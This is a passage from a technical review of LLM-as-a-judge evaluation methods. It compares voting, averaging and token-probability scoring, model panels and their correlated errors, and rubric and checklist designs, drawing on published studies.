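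In a best-of-five vote between two options, an evaluator can stop as soon as one option has three votes, because the remaining samples cannot change the verdict. This takes 3.9 calls on average when *p* = 0.7 and 3.3 when *p* = 0.9. It is much harder to stop early with a statistical guarantee that the leading verdict is the one the judge gives most often. Mouzouni's rule for this cannot stop before 53 samples at an error rate of 5%, which is more than most evaluators would draw.

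### Vote, median or mean

Numerical scores contain more information than a choice between two options, and a majority vote discards much of it. Suppose a judge scores response A as 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, and response B as 7 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1. The most likely score for both is 7, so as the number of samples grows, a majority vote tends toward a tie, while the mean scores tend toward 7.4 for A and 7.1 for B.

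With five samples of each response, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Method | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31.5% | 67.9% | 0.6% |
| Mean score | 78.6% | 15.8% | 5.6% |

More samples make the vote worse at separating the two responses. With 25 samples of each, the vote puts A ahead only 15% of the time and otherwise ties, while the mean puts A ahead about 99% of the time. With only five samples, though, the mean wrongly puts B ahead more often than the vote does, so an evaluator who would much rather report a tie than a wrong winner might still prefer the vote or require a minimum gap between the means.

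The median, the middle score when the samples are in order, gives the same result as the vote in this example because only two scores are possible. The two can differ when scores are more spread out. If a judge gives 5 with probability 0.4, 8 with 0.35 and 9 with 0.25, the vote tends toward 5, even though the judge gives 8 or higher 60% of the time. The median tends toward 8 and the mean toward 7.05.

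The median's main advantage is that it resists outliers. If nine samples give a score of 8 and the tenth gives a 1 because the judge misread the scale, the mean drops to 7.3 and the median stays at 8. But the median of an odd number of whole-number scores is always a whole number, so it produces many ties. Rounding the mean has the same problem, since 7.4 and 7.1 both become 7.

In the main empirical comparison, Wang and colleagues tested four judges on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They compared the mean of the judge's distribution over verdicts with its mode, the single most likely verdict. A majority vote approaches the mode as the number of samples grows, and a judge normally outputs the mode at temperature 0. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases (77%) and had the advantage in all three formats: pointwise scoring,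 pairwise comparison and ranking.

If the two methods were equally good and the cases were independent, the mean would win about 60 of the 120 cases, and 92 wins would be extremely unlikely. The cases share judges and test items, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests, but it still clearly favors the mean. The number of wins does not measure the size of the improvement. In Liu and colleagues' study of news summaries, averaging raised GPT-4's rank correlation with human ratings by only 0.012.

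Wang and colleagues also tried risk-averse methods, which often improved accuracy further. These methods penalize an output when the judge gives substantial probability to a low score. They would rank an essay that always gets a 6 above one that gets a 3 half the time and a 9 the other half, even though both have a mean score of 6.

### When the vote and the mean agree

For a pairwise comparison with two possible verdicts, the majority vote and the mean always choose the same winner. If the evaluator records a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as 0, the mean is the share of samples that favor A, which exceeds one half exactly when A has the majority. The mean can still be useful for reporting how strongly the judge prefers A.

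Majority voting and averaging can give different results when the judge can declare a tie or say how much better one answer is. Suppose 7 of 20 samples favor A, 4 favor B and 9 declare a tie. The majority vote is a tie, since that is the most common verdict. If A counts as +1, B as −1 and a tie as 0, the mean is +0.15, a slight preference for A. Which result is correct depends on how readily the judge declares ties compared with the people whose judgments it is supposed to match.

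Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that majority voting is inconsistent when ties are possible. Their method calibrates the final verdict using the full pattern of votes, including the number of ties, so it can treat a 5–3 split differently from an 8–0 split even though the same option wins both. The evaluator must calibrate this method before using it, which isn't necessary for a majority vote or a mean.

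### Token probabilities in place of repeated calls

When a provider exposes token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate a mean score or a degree of preference from one call instead of estimating it from many. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes and all those that mean no, and then calculates

P(yes) = (total for yes) / (total for yes + total for no)

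If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, a single call would probably return "yes" for both. The evaluator can still rank the two answers by using the probabilities themselves.

The calculation for scores is similar. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT rates research from one to four stars. The listed probabilities are 0.3 for four stars, 0.1 for three and 0.1 for two. The rest belongs to tokens that are not scores or are missing from the list. Dividing the three probabilities by their total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the mean score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4.

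One call that returns token probabilities is equivalent to sampling the final token an unlimited number of times. For response A in the earlier example, the standard error of the mean is 0.22 with five sampled scores and 0.11 with 20, while the mean computed from the token probabilities is 7.4 with no sampling error. Neither method changes the systematic error.

The method has several practical limits:

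- **Access.** Some providers do not expose token probabilities at all, and the evaluator then has to sample. Others return only the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, received only the top 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which used the same approach for ratings from 0 to 5, gave missing digits the lowest probability on the list. The choice matters little if the missing scores were very unlikely anyway.
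- **Scores that take several tokens.** A score of 3.8 may consist of the tokens "3", "." and "8". The probability of "3" then covers every score from 3 to 3.9, which, as *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out, makes it a noisy guide to the score. A scale from 1 to 5 in whole numbers avoids the problem, and the mean can still fall between them.
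- **Finding the score.** A judge that explains itself may write other digits first, such as "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* therefore looks for the digit that follows the label "Score:". A manual check of 300 outputs found no extraction errors.

A chain of thought causes a more basic problem, because the final token probabilities reflect only the reasoning in that one call. Suppose half of a judge's chains of thought lead it to a confident 2 and the other half to a confident 4. Any single call will put nearly all the probability on one of those scores. Estimating the true mean of 3 therefore still requires several calls, each with its own chain of thought, although averaging the probabilities at the end of each chain removes the small amount of noise in the last step.

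### Chain of thought and reasoning judges

Wang and colleagues found that asking a judge for a chain of thought, which evaluators often do in the hope of a better verdict, narrowed its distribution over scores and often lowered its accuracy when scoring outputs. A likely reason is that once a judge has written an argument for a 7, it puts nearly all the probability on 7. The mean then almost equals the mode and loses the extra information that made it useful. In pairwise ranking, a chain of thought sometimes helped. This makes sense if the narrowing causes the harm, since the spread of the distribution matters less when the judge only has to pick a winner.

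Newer models trained to reason before answering can gain much more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with their "thinking" mode on, with it off, and with three non-thinking answers combined. The figures below are averages over the benchmark's four categories.

| Judge | One answer, no thinking | Three answers, no thinking | One answer, thinking |
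|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9% | 53.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 80.0% | 89.7% |

Thinking added about 10 points for every model, while combining three answers added between 0.5 and 1.8. For the 4B model, thinking multiplied computation by 1.8, and sampling three answers multiplied it by 3. The factor of 3 somewhat overstates the computation repeated sampling needs, because it apparently counts the full prompt each time, and a server can process a prompt once and draw several answers from it. But even if the extra samples had taken no computation, the gap of nearly 10 points would have remained.

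The majority-vote formula suggests why the gap is so large. Repeated sampling doesn't change *p* on any item, but reasoning can raise it from below one half to above. Thinking helped the 4B model most on reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. A model that answers such a problem without working it out may be wrong in nearly every sample, in which case voting cannot help.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because RewardBench is a pairwise test and all three judges were small. The benefit may shrink for larger models and less clear-cut tasks. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of images and text, found that thinking consistently helped models with about 8 billion parameters. Of the two models with about 30 billion, InternVL3.5 did not improve significantly, while Qwen3-VL judged reasoning tasks better but open-ended ones slightly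 worse.

Repeated sampling can still help when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. Dadkhahi and colleagues report that single verdicts from thinking judges are noisy in pairwise comparisons. All six judges in Peng and colleagues' voting experiment had thinking enabled, and one of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gained 4.3 points from five votes on the coding records. Its reasoning must therefore have led to different verdicts on different runs.

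## Does a panel of different models do better than one model asked repeatedly?

A panel of different models can correct errors that repeated sampling leaves in place, but only if the models make mistakes on different items, and current models often make them on the same ones. In recent tests, panels rarely beat their best member by a clear margin and sometimes did much worse. Still, extra votes from other models seem to add more information than extra samples from the same model.

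### Why the models must err on different items

Each model has its own systematic error, and averaging across models can reduce the part that differs. Suppose the systematic error *b* consists of a part *g* that all models share and a part specific to each model, which averages zero across models and has variance *t*². The expected squared error is then

- *g*² + *t*² + *s*²/*k* for one model sampled *k* times
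- *g*² + *t*²/*k* + *s*²/*k* for *k* models sampled once each

With *g* = 0.3, *t* = 0.4 and *s* = 1, the expected squared error is 0.375 for eight samples from one model and 0.235 for one sample from each of eight models. If the models shared all of their systematic error (*g* = 0.5 and *t* = 0), it would be 0.375 for both methods.

The overlap matters just as much for verdicts. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of items and the evaluator takes their majority vote:

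| Where the judges err | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Never two on the same item | 100% |
| Independently of each other | 89.6% |
| All three on the same items | 80% |
| Always exactly two on the same item | 70% |

The last row shows that a panel can do worse than every one of its members.

### The 2024 proposal

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. Running the panel cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4. In three of the tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the paper used kappa to measure their agreement with human annotators. In another, the judges compared chatbots, and the paper used Kendall's tau to measure how closely their ranking matched the one from users'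 votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot Arena (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all of these tasks, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline. On Natural Questions, even the worst of the small models had a kappa 0.099 higher than GPT-4's. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

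The panel beat its best member by 0.014 and 0.004 on two of the question sets and lost to it by 0.006 on the third. Its lead on Chatbot Arena is numerically larger, but the tau values are consistent with a ranking of only nine chatbots. If there were nine, the panel's lead over Haiku is equivalent to putting one more pair of chatbots in the right order.

### Counting effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of newer models overlap. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, labeled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people,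 and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The correlation between two judges' lists is φ. It is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors give no information about the other's. From the average φ over all pairs, Kohli calculated the number of effective votes in a panel of *k* judges:

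effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of *k* independent votes has variance *v*/*k*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance rises to *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*, the same as for a smaller number of independent votes.

On MNLI the average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same φ would have 1.95. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

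Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would be if the judges kept their individual error patterns but erred independently on items of similar difficulty. The last row of the table comes from RewardBench, where the same judges compared 1,000 pairs of answers.

| Dataset | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
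| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 7 to 22 points below what would be expected if its members made independent errors. It matched its best member on MNLI and scored below that member on the other three datasets.

Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than independent errors would predict. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, since the panel was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

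Some of this overlap probably comes from ambiguous items. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong on them. Ambiguity cannot explain all of the overlap, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Human labels also overlap, but less. Kohli estimates that ten labels per item amount to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

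### Why the two studies are compatible

Verga and colleagues (2024) compared their panel mainly with GPT-4 and also reported results for every member. Kohli incorrectly writes that they compared it with the average individual judge. The two studies' results are compatible because the best member was hard to beat in both studies, even though GPT-4 was easy to beat.

Kohli's panel also beat a weaker baseline, the average accuracy of its nine judges, by 4.5 points on MNLI (72.0% against 67.5%).

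An evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and the best judge differs between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench but scored only 68.3% on MNLI. An evaluator who chose it for MNLI because of its SNLI result would have done worse than the panel. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard against choosing a poor judge, even if it seldom improves on a good one.

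### Weighting the votes and choosing the members

Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

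Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong. Relying entirely on one judge is also a weighting scheme, and giving all the weight to the best member would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI. The 11% figure applies to the methods Kohli tested and is not an upper limit.

More elaborate ways of combining votes need more labels. Nine judges with two possible verdicts can produce 512 patterns of votes, so 1,000 labeled items would supply only about two examples per pattern on average. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore recommends choosing a panel's size based on how many human labels are available to calibrate it. Labels may be more useful for training a single judge than for calibrating a panel. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of which advertising in chatbot answers people prefer, one small Qwen3 judge trained on human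 preferences was more accurate than a majority vote of eight untrained judges.

Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, the average φ on MNLI was 0.389 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same family. The highest φ, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking for a chain of thought raised the average φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

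Dropping strong judges that duplicate each other may help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared every possible panel of five or seven judges from a pool of 32, using Kohli's three datasets and a set of online comments labeled for toxicity. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. These gains are small and probably overstated, since Li, Yu and Li chose and scored the panels on the same items.

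### Larger panels and newer judges

Adding many more judges gave almost no benefit. Li and colleagues found that all 32 judges together provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on Kohli's datasets, no more than Kohli's nine judges did.

They also measured how closely the panel's votes matched the spread of human labels on each item, which matters when people legitimately disagree. By this measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the highest of these only to about 4.

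Newer models also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and to Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any reasoning. They expected such different designs to make errors on different items. On Jev's most confident errors on graded criteria, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Taking the panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than using its best member, whether the judges assessed one criterion at a time or a whole rubric, and whether they were cheap or more expensive models.

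Judges on a panel can agree with each other much more than they agree with real outcomes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict which of two versions had won in real A/B tests. The kappa between judges that differed in model or prompt was three to four times as high as the kappa between the judges and the actual results.

### Panels compared with repeated samples

The effective-votes formula also applies to repeated samples from one judge, where φ is the correlation between the judge's errors on different runs. The correlations Yang and colleagues measured on LLMBar are well above the average in Kohli's panel.

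The most direct comparison comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which looked at models solving problems rather than judging answers. It measured the correlation within and between models on the same problems.

| Source of the votes | Error correlation | Effective votes from five | Limit with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 judge, LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | 0.944–0.972 | 1.02–1.05 | 1.03–1.06 |
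| One MiniMax judge, LLMBar (Yang and colleagues) | 0.664–0.706 | 1.31–1.37 | 1.42–1.51 |
| Different judges, MNLI (Kohli) | 0.391 | 1.95 | 2.56 |
| One model solving problems (Liu) | 0.68 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| Models from one family solving problems (Liu) | 0.52 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Models from different families solving problems (Liu) | 0.47 | 1.74 | 2.13 |

The judging rows use different datasets, so only the comparison between Liu's rows is controlled. But all of the rows support the conclusion that five different models provide more information than five samples from one model, though far less than five independent votes would.

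On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among four models, with one answer from each, solved 21, while a vote over 32 samples from one of those models solved 13. Part of that lead could come from the other models being stronger. But when Liu matched the panels for size and average accuracy, panels of different models still led by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, or about four or five problems.

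Judges will probably gain less than this. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can scatter over many numbers, so the correct answer can win with only a few votes, but in a pairwise comparison without ties, two wrong judges must give the same verdict. Liu also notes that voting does not beat the strongest model when the members are very unequal in strength.

### Replacing the judge instead

Yang and colleagues also formed juries from different models, and these too were less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. Choosing a better single judge made a much larger difference on LLMBar, where five votes from Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.2% accuracy and GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%.

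Moving to a larger or newer model in the same family improved results less reliably. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighboring sizes or releases, and only two showed significant gains after correction for the number of tests. Both gains came from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with the 4B version.

Pairs of judges also debated before giving a verdict. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, 24.3 points above their accuracy in the first round. This is no better than GLM-5.1 alone, so the weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. The software also counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, which could account for some of the apparent gain, and it kept no record of how often this happened.

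### Finding items on which the panel agrees and is wrong

The number of votes on each side cannot reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a risk score called SCUR that looks for other warning signs and needs no human labels. It uses the probabilities that judges assign to each verdict, and a statistical model that predicts each judge's probability from the responses of the others. The score combines three signals:

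- *U* is high when the average predicted probability is near one half, so the panel has no clear preference.
- *C* is high when judges are unsure or their probabilities differ from what the rest of the panel would predict.
- *S* is high when swapping the answers or changing the rubric shifts the probabilities a lot.

SCUR expresses each signal as a percentile among unlabeled items, written as a number from 0 to 1, and combines them as

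risk = 1 − ∛((1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*))

On one item, four of five judges chose the wrong answer. The item's percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which give a risk of 1 − ∛(0.017 × 0.033 × 0.167) ≈ 0.955. On another item, all 17 judges preferred an answer that people had rejected. Counting votes would give no sign of uncertainty, but the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers, and SCUR gave it a risk of 0.967.

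Ba and colleagues tested SCUR on five benchmarks, where majority votes were wrong on 26.9% of items on average. The error rate was 14.7% among the half of items that SCUR rated least risky, compared with 17.4% for the best competing method, which measures how uncertain the panel's average probability is. The simpler method therefore provides most of the benefit.

SCUR has a clearer advantage when the votes can't distinguish wrong verdicts from correct ones. Ba and colleagues compared pairs of items where each judge had voted the same way on both. When one verdict was wrong and the other correct, SCUR assigned the higher risk to the wrong one 69.3% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing.

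These rates leave many shared errors undetected. If every judge confidently prefers the longer answer, and still does when the order or rubric changes, all three signals will be low. LLMBar's adversarial comparisons may contain many such cases. On LLMBar items where the panel's average confidence was at least 80%, SCUR ranked wrong verdicts above correct ones only 53.9% of the time. But each test split contained just 83 items before that filter.

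The full score also takes many model calls. LLMBar required 30 per item, because five judges each assessed the item under six combinations of answer order and rubric. The judges answered with a single letter and no chain of thought, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason first, whose final probabilities are a poor measure of their uncertainty. Ba and colleagues recommend using the score to decide which items people should review, and caution that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

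## What do richer criteria consist of, and which kinds help?

Evaluators can give a judge more guidance by describing what each score means, showing it a correct answer or graded examples, or splitting the judgment into smaller questions. Concrete examples chosen by people often help, though usually only a little. Splitting the judgment helps in some tests and hurts in others, partly because the evaluator then has to combine several verdicts into one. Criteria written or expanded by a language model can make a judge much worse.

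### Six ways to instruct a judge

Suppose a chatbot has to explain why there are seasons to a ten-year-old in Canada, in at most 60 words. It answers: "The Earth is tilted. In summer, our half leans toward the Sun, so sunlight hits us more directly and the days are longer. We are also closer to the Sun in summer, which makes it even warmer." The last sentence is false, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, but the rest is correct.

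The simplest instruction is a one-sentence criterion, such as "Rate the accuracy of this answer from 1 to 5." It specifies which quality to assess, takes a minute to write and works for any question. But the judge still has to decide whether one false sentence in a good explanation deserves a 2 or a 4, and it may decide differently on each run.

Descriptions of the score levels remove much of that uncertainty. The evaluator could add that a 5 contains no false statements, a 3 gives the right cause but makes one false statement, and a 1 gives the wrong cause. The answer about the seasons would then get a 3. Someone has to write a description for every level of every criterion, but the same descriptions can be reused for many questions and add little to the cost of a call. In tests on conversations, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more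 detailed criteria made scores vary much less when the prompt changed.

A judge that misses the false sentence will still give the answer a 5. A reference answer can supply the missing fact, for instance that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. Worked solutions helped GPT-4 in this way when it judged answers to Zheng and colleagues' math questions. However, the evaluator needs a correct answer for every question, and the judge may mark down a good answer that differs from the reference.

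Graded examples show the judge other answers with the scores people gave them. They can convey standards that are hard to put into words, such as how simple an explanation for a ten-year-old should be. But people have to grade the examples first, and including them can make the prompt several times longer.

A checklist replaces the score with yes/no questions, such as "Does the answer name the Earth's tilt as the cause?" and "Is every statement true?" The judge no longer has to weigh one fault against another, and the evaluator can see which requirement the answer failed. But asking each question separately multiplies the number of model calls.

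A rubric written for a single question lists what a good answer contains and which mistakes to look for. For a question about the seasons, it might include "Claims that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer", which points the judge to the exact error. These rubrics take the most work to write, because each one fits only one question. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* that a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question.

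Language models can write such rubrics more cheaply. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 solve each math problem several times and compare its correct and flawed solutions. GPT-5 used the differences to list steps to expect, errors to penalize and optional extras to reward. This method produced rubrics for 16,000 problems, but it works only when the correct answer is known.

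### How much difference the detail makes

More detailed instructions often change scores only slightly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale. A longer one added instructions and three examples, and the longest also described the score levels and gave a step-by-step procedure.

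For sentiment, the judges' agreement with human ratings (alpha) was about 0.96 with every prompt. For toxicity, on which people agreed less with each other, it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest. Much of that gain came from one scale, −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. The longer prompts therefore helped mostly by correcting this misreading of the scale.

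The same models also checked answers to 600 difficult questions against the known correct answers. The amount of detail in the prompt changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but more detail made the judges stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers, compared with 52.4% with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of the labels for this test from near-unanimous verdicts by the judges, so it could not detect errors that nearly all the judges shared.

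### From several verdicts to one

An evaluator who splits a judgment into criteria usually combines the verdicts with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

Each *v* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the weights *w* add up to 1. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), rubric-based judges typically use equal weights, so the score is the share of criteria the answer meets.

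Equal weights and expert weights can choose different winners. Let answer A be the one about the seasons, and let answer B contain no errors but run to 90 words and leave out the longer days:

| Criterion | Expert weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Earth's tilt as the cause | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains no false statement | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses words a ten-year-old knows | 2 | Yes | Yes |
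| Has at most 60 words | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the longer days in summer | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Score with equal weights** | | **80%** | **60%** |
| **Score with expert weights** | | **64%** | **86%** |

In a starker example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Minor criteria may also produce less reliable verdicts, which equal weights count as much as the others. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges agreed less on "nice-to-have" criteria (kappa 0.477) than on supporting criteria (0.566) or core ones (0.532).

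Sharma and colleagues let experts choose weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for mistakes. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for naming the tilt, 3 for the more direct sunlight, 2 for simple words and −4 for claiming that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Answer A, which does all four, scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.6.

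The choice of weights may matter less on average than these examples suggest. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the same verdicts on the same criteria in four ways. The resulting pairwise preferences were 72.2% to 73.2% accurate with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% accurate with another. The study did not compare expert weights with equal ones, so accuracy might still differ between those two.

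An evaluator can also require an answer to meet every criterion, in which case both A and B fail. This rule becomes very strict as the list grows. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass. The evaluator can instead have the judge go through the criteria and then give its own overall score. The judge can then weight the criteria differently in each case, but the evaluator cannot see or control the weights.

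### What the checks ask for

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying et al., 2026) shows that the content of a checklist can matter far more than its format or the choice of judge. LLM judges graded security reports that were either correct or contained a planted flaw, and a report passed only if it met every check. The judges passed 95.8% of the correct reports when using six handwritten checks, but only 4.2% when using twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. They rejected every flawed report with both lists. Presenting the checks as a paragraph or as 1-to-5 ratings, or switching to another Claude model as the judge, changed the share of correct reports that passed by only about four percentage points.

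The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem. The handwritten list's author knew which flaws the reports might contain. This advantage could explain why the handwritten list caught every flaw, but not why the model-written list rejected nearly every correct report.

Asgari and colleagues also tested general checklists written by Claude Opus 5.5 on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked whether answers were faithful to their sources. The last column below averages the two rates.

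| Instructions | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Some of the added checks forbade any conclusion that went beyond the source. But answering a question from several passages often requires a small inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, so most of the loss came from failing an answer over a single "no". On the security reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed a model-written checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%. However, allowing one "no" also passes any flawed report that fails only one check.

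Checklists seem to help more in pairwise comparison than in pointwise scoring. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with six types of model-written checklist. On pairwise comparisons from LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only on items where ten runs without one gave inconsistent results. This made a significant difference for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type in pairwise comparison, but for none in pointwise scoring. No type of checklist was best for every judge.

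### Essay scoring

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested several changes to the judge's instructions on two tasks that people had already graded, essay scoring and instruction following. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Each judge's score was an average weighted by token probabilities, and the study measured the judges' agreement with the human grades using Kendall's tau.

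The essays were students' answers to three writing prompts. People had scored each essay overall and on four or five qualities, such as organization or language. The LLM judges scored these qualities all in one call, in separate calls, or in separate calls that also included three graded essays and background on the students and the grading. The table shows tau for each writing prompt, averaged over the qualities.

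| Judge and writing prompt | One joint call | Separate calls | Separate calls with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt 1 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o, prompt 4 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, prompt 6 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Llama, prompt 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama, prompt 4 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Llama, prompt 6 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

GPT-4o agreed more closely with people on all 13 qualities when given examples and context, and most of the gains were statistically significant. Llama's agreement with people improved on only one of the three writing prompts. Huynh and colleagues added the examples and context together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

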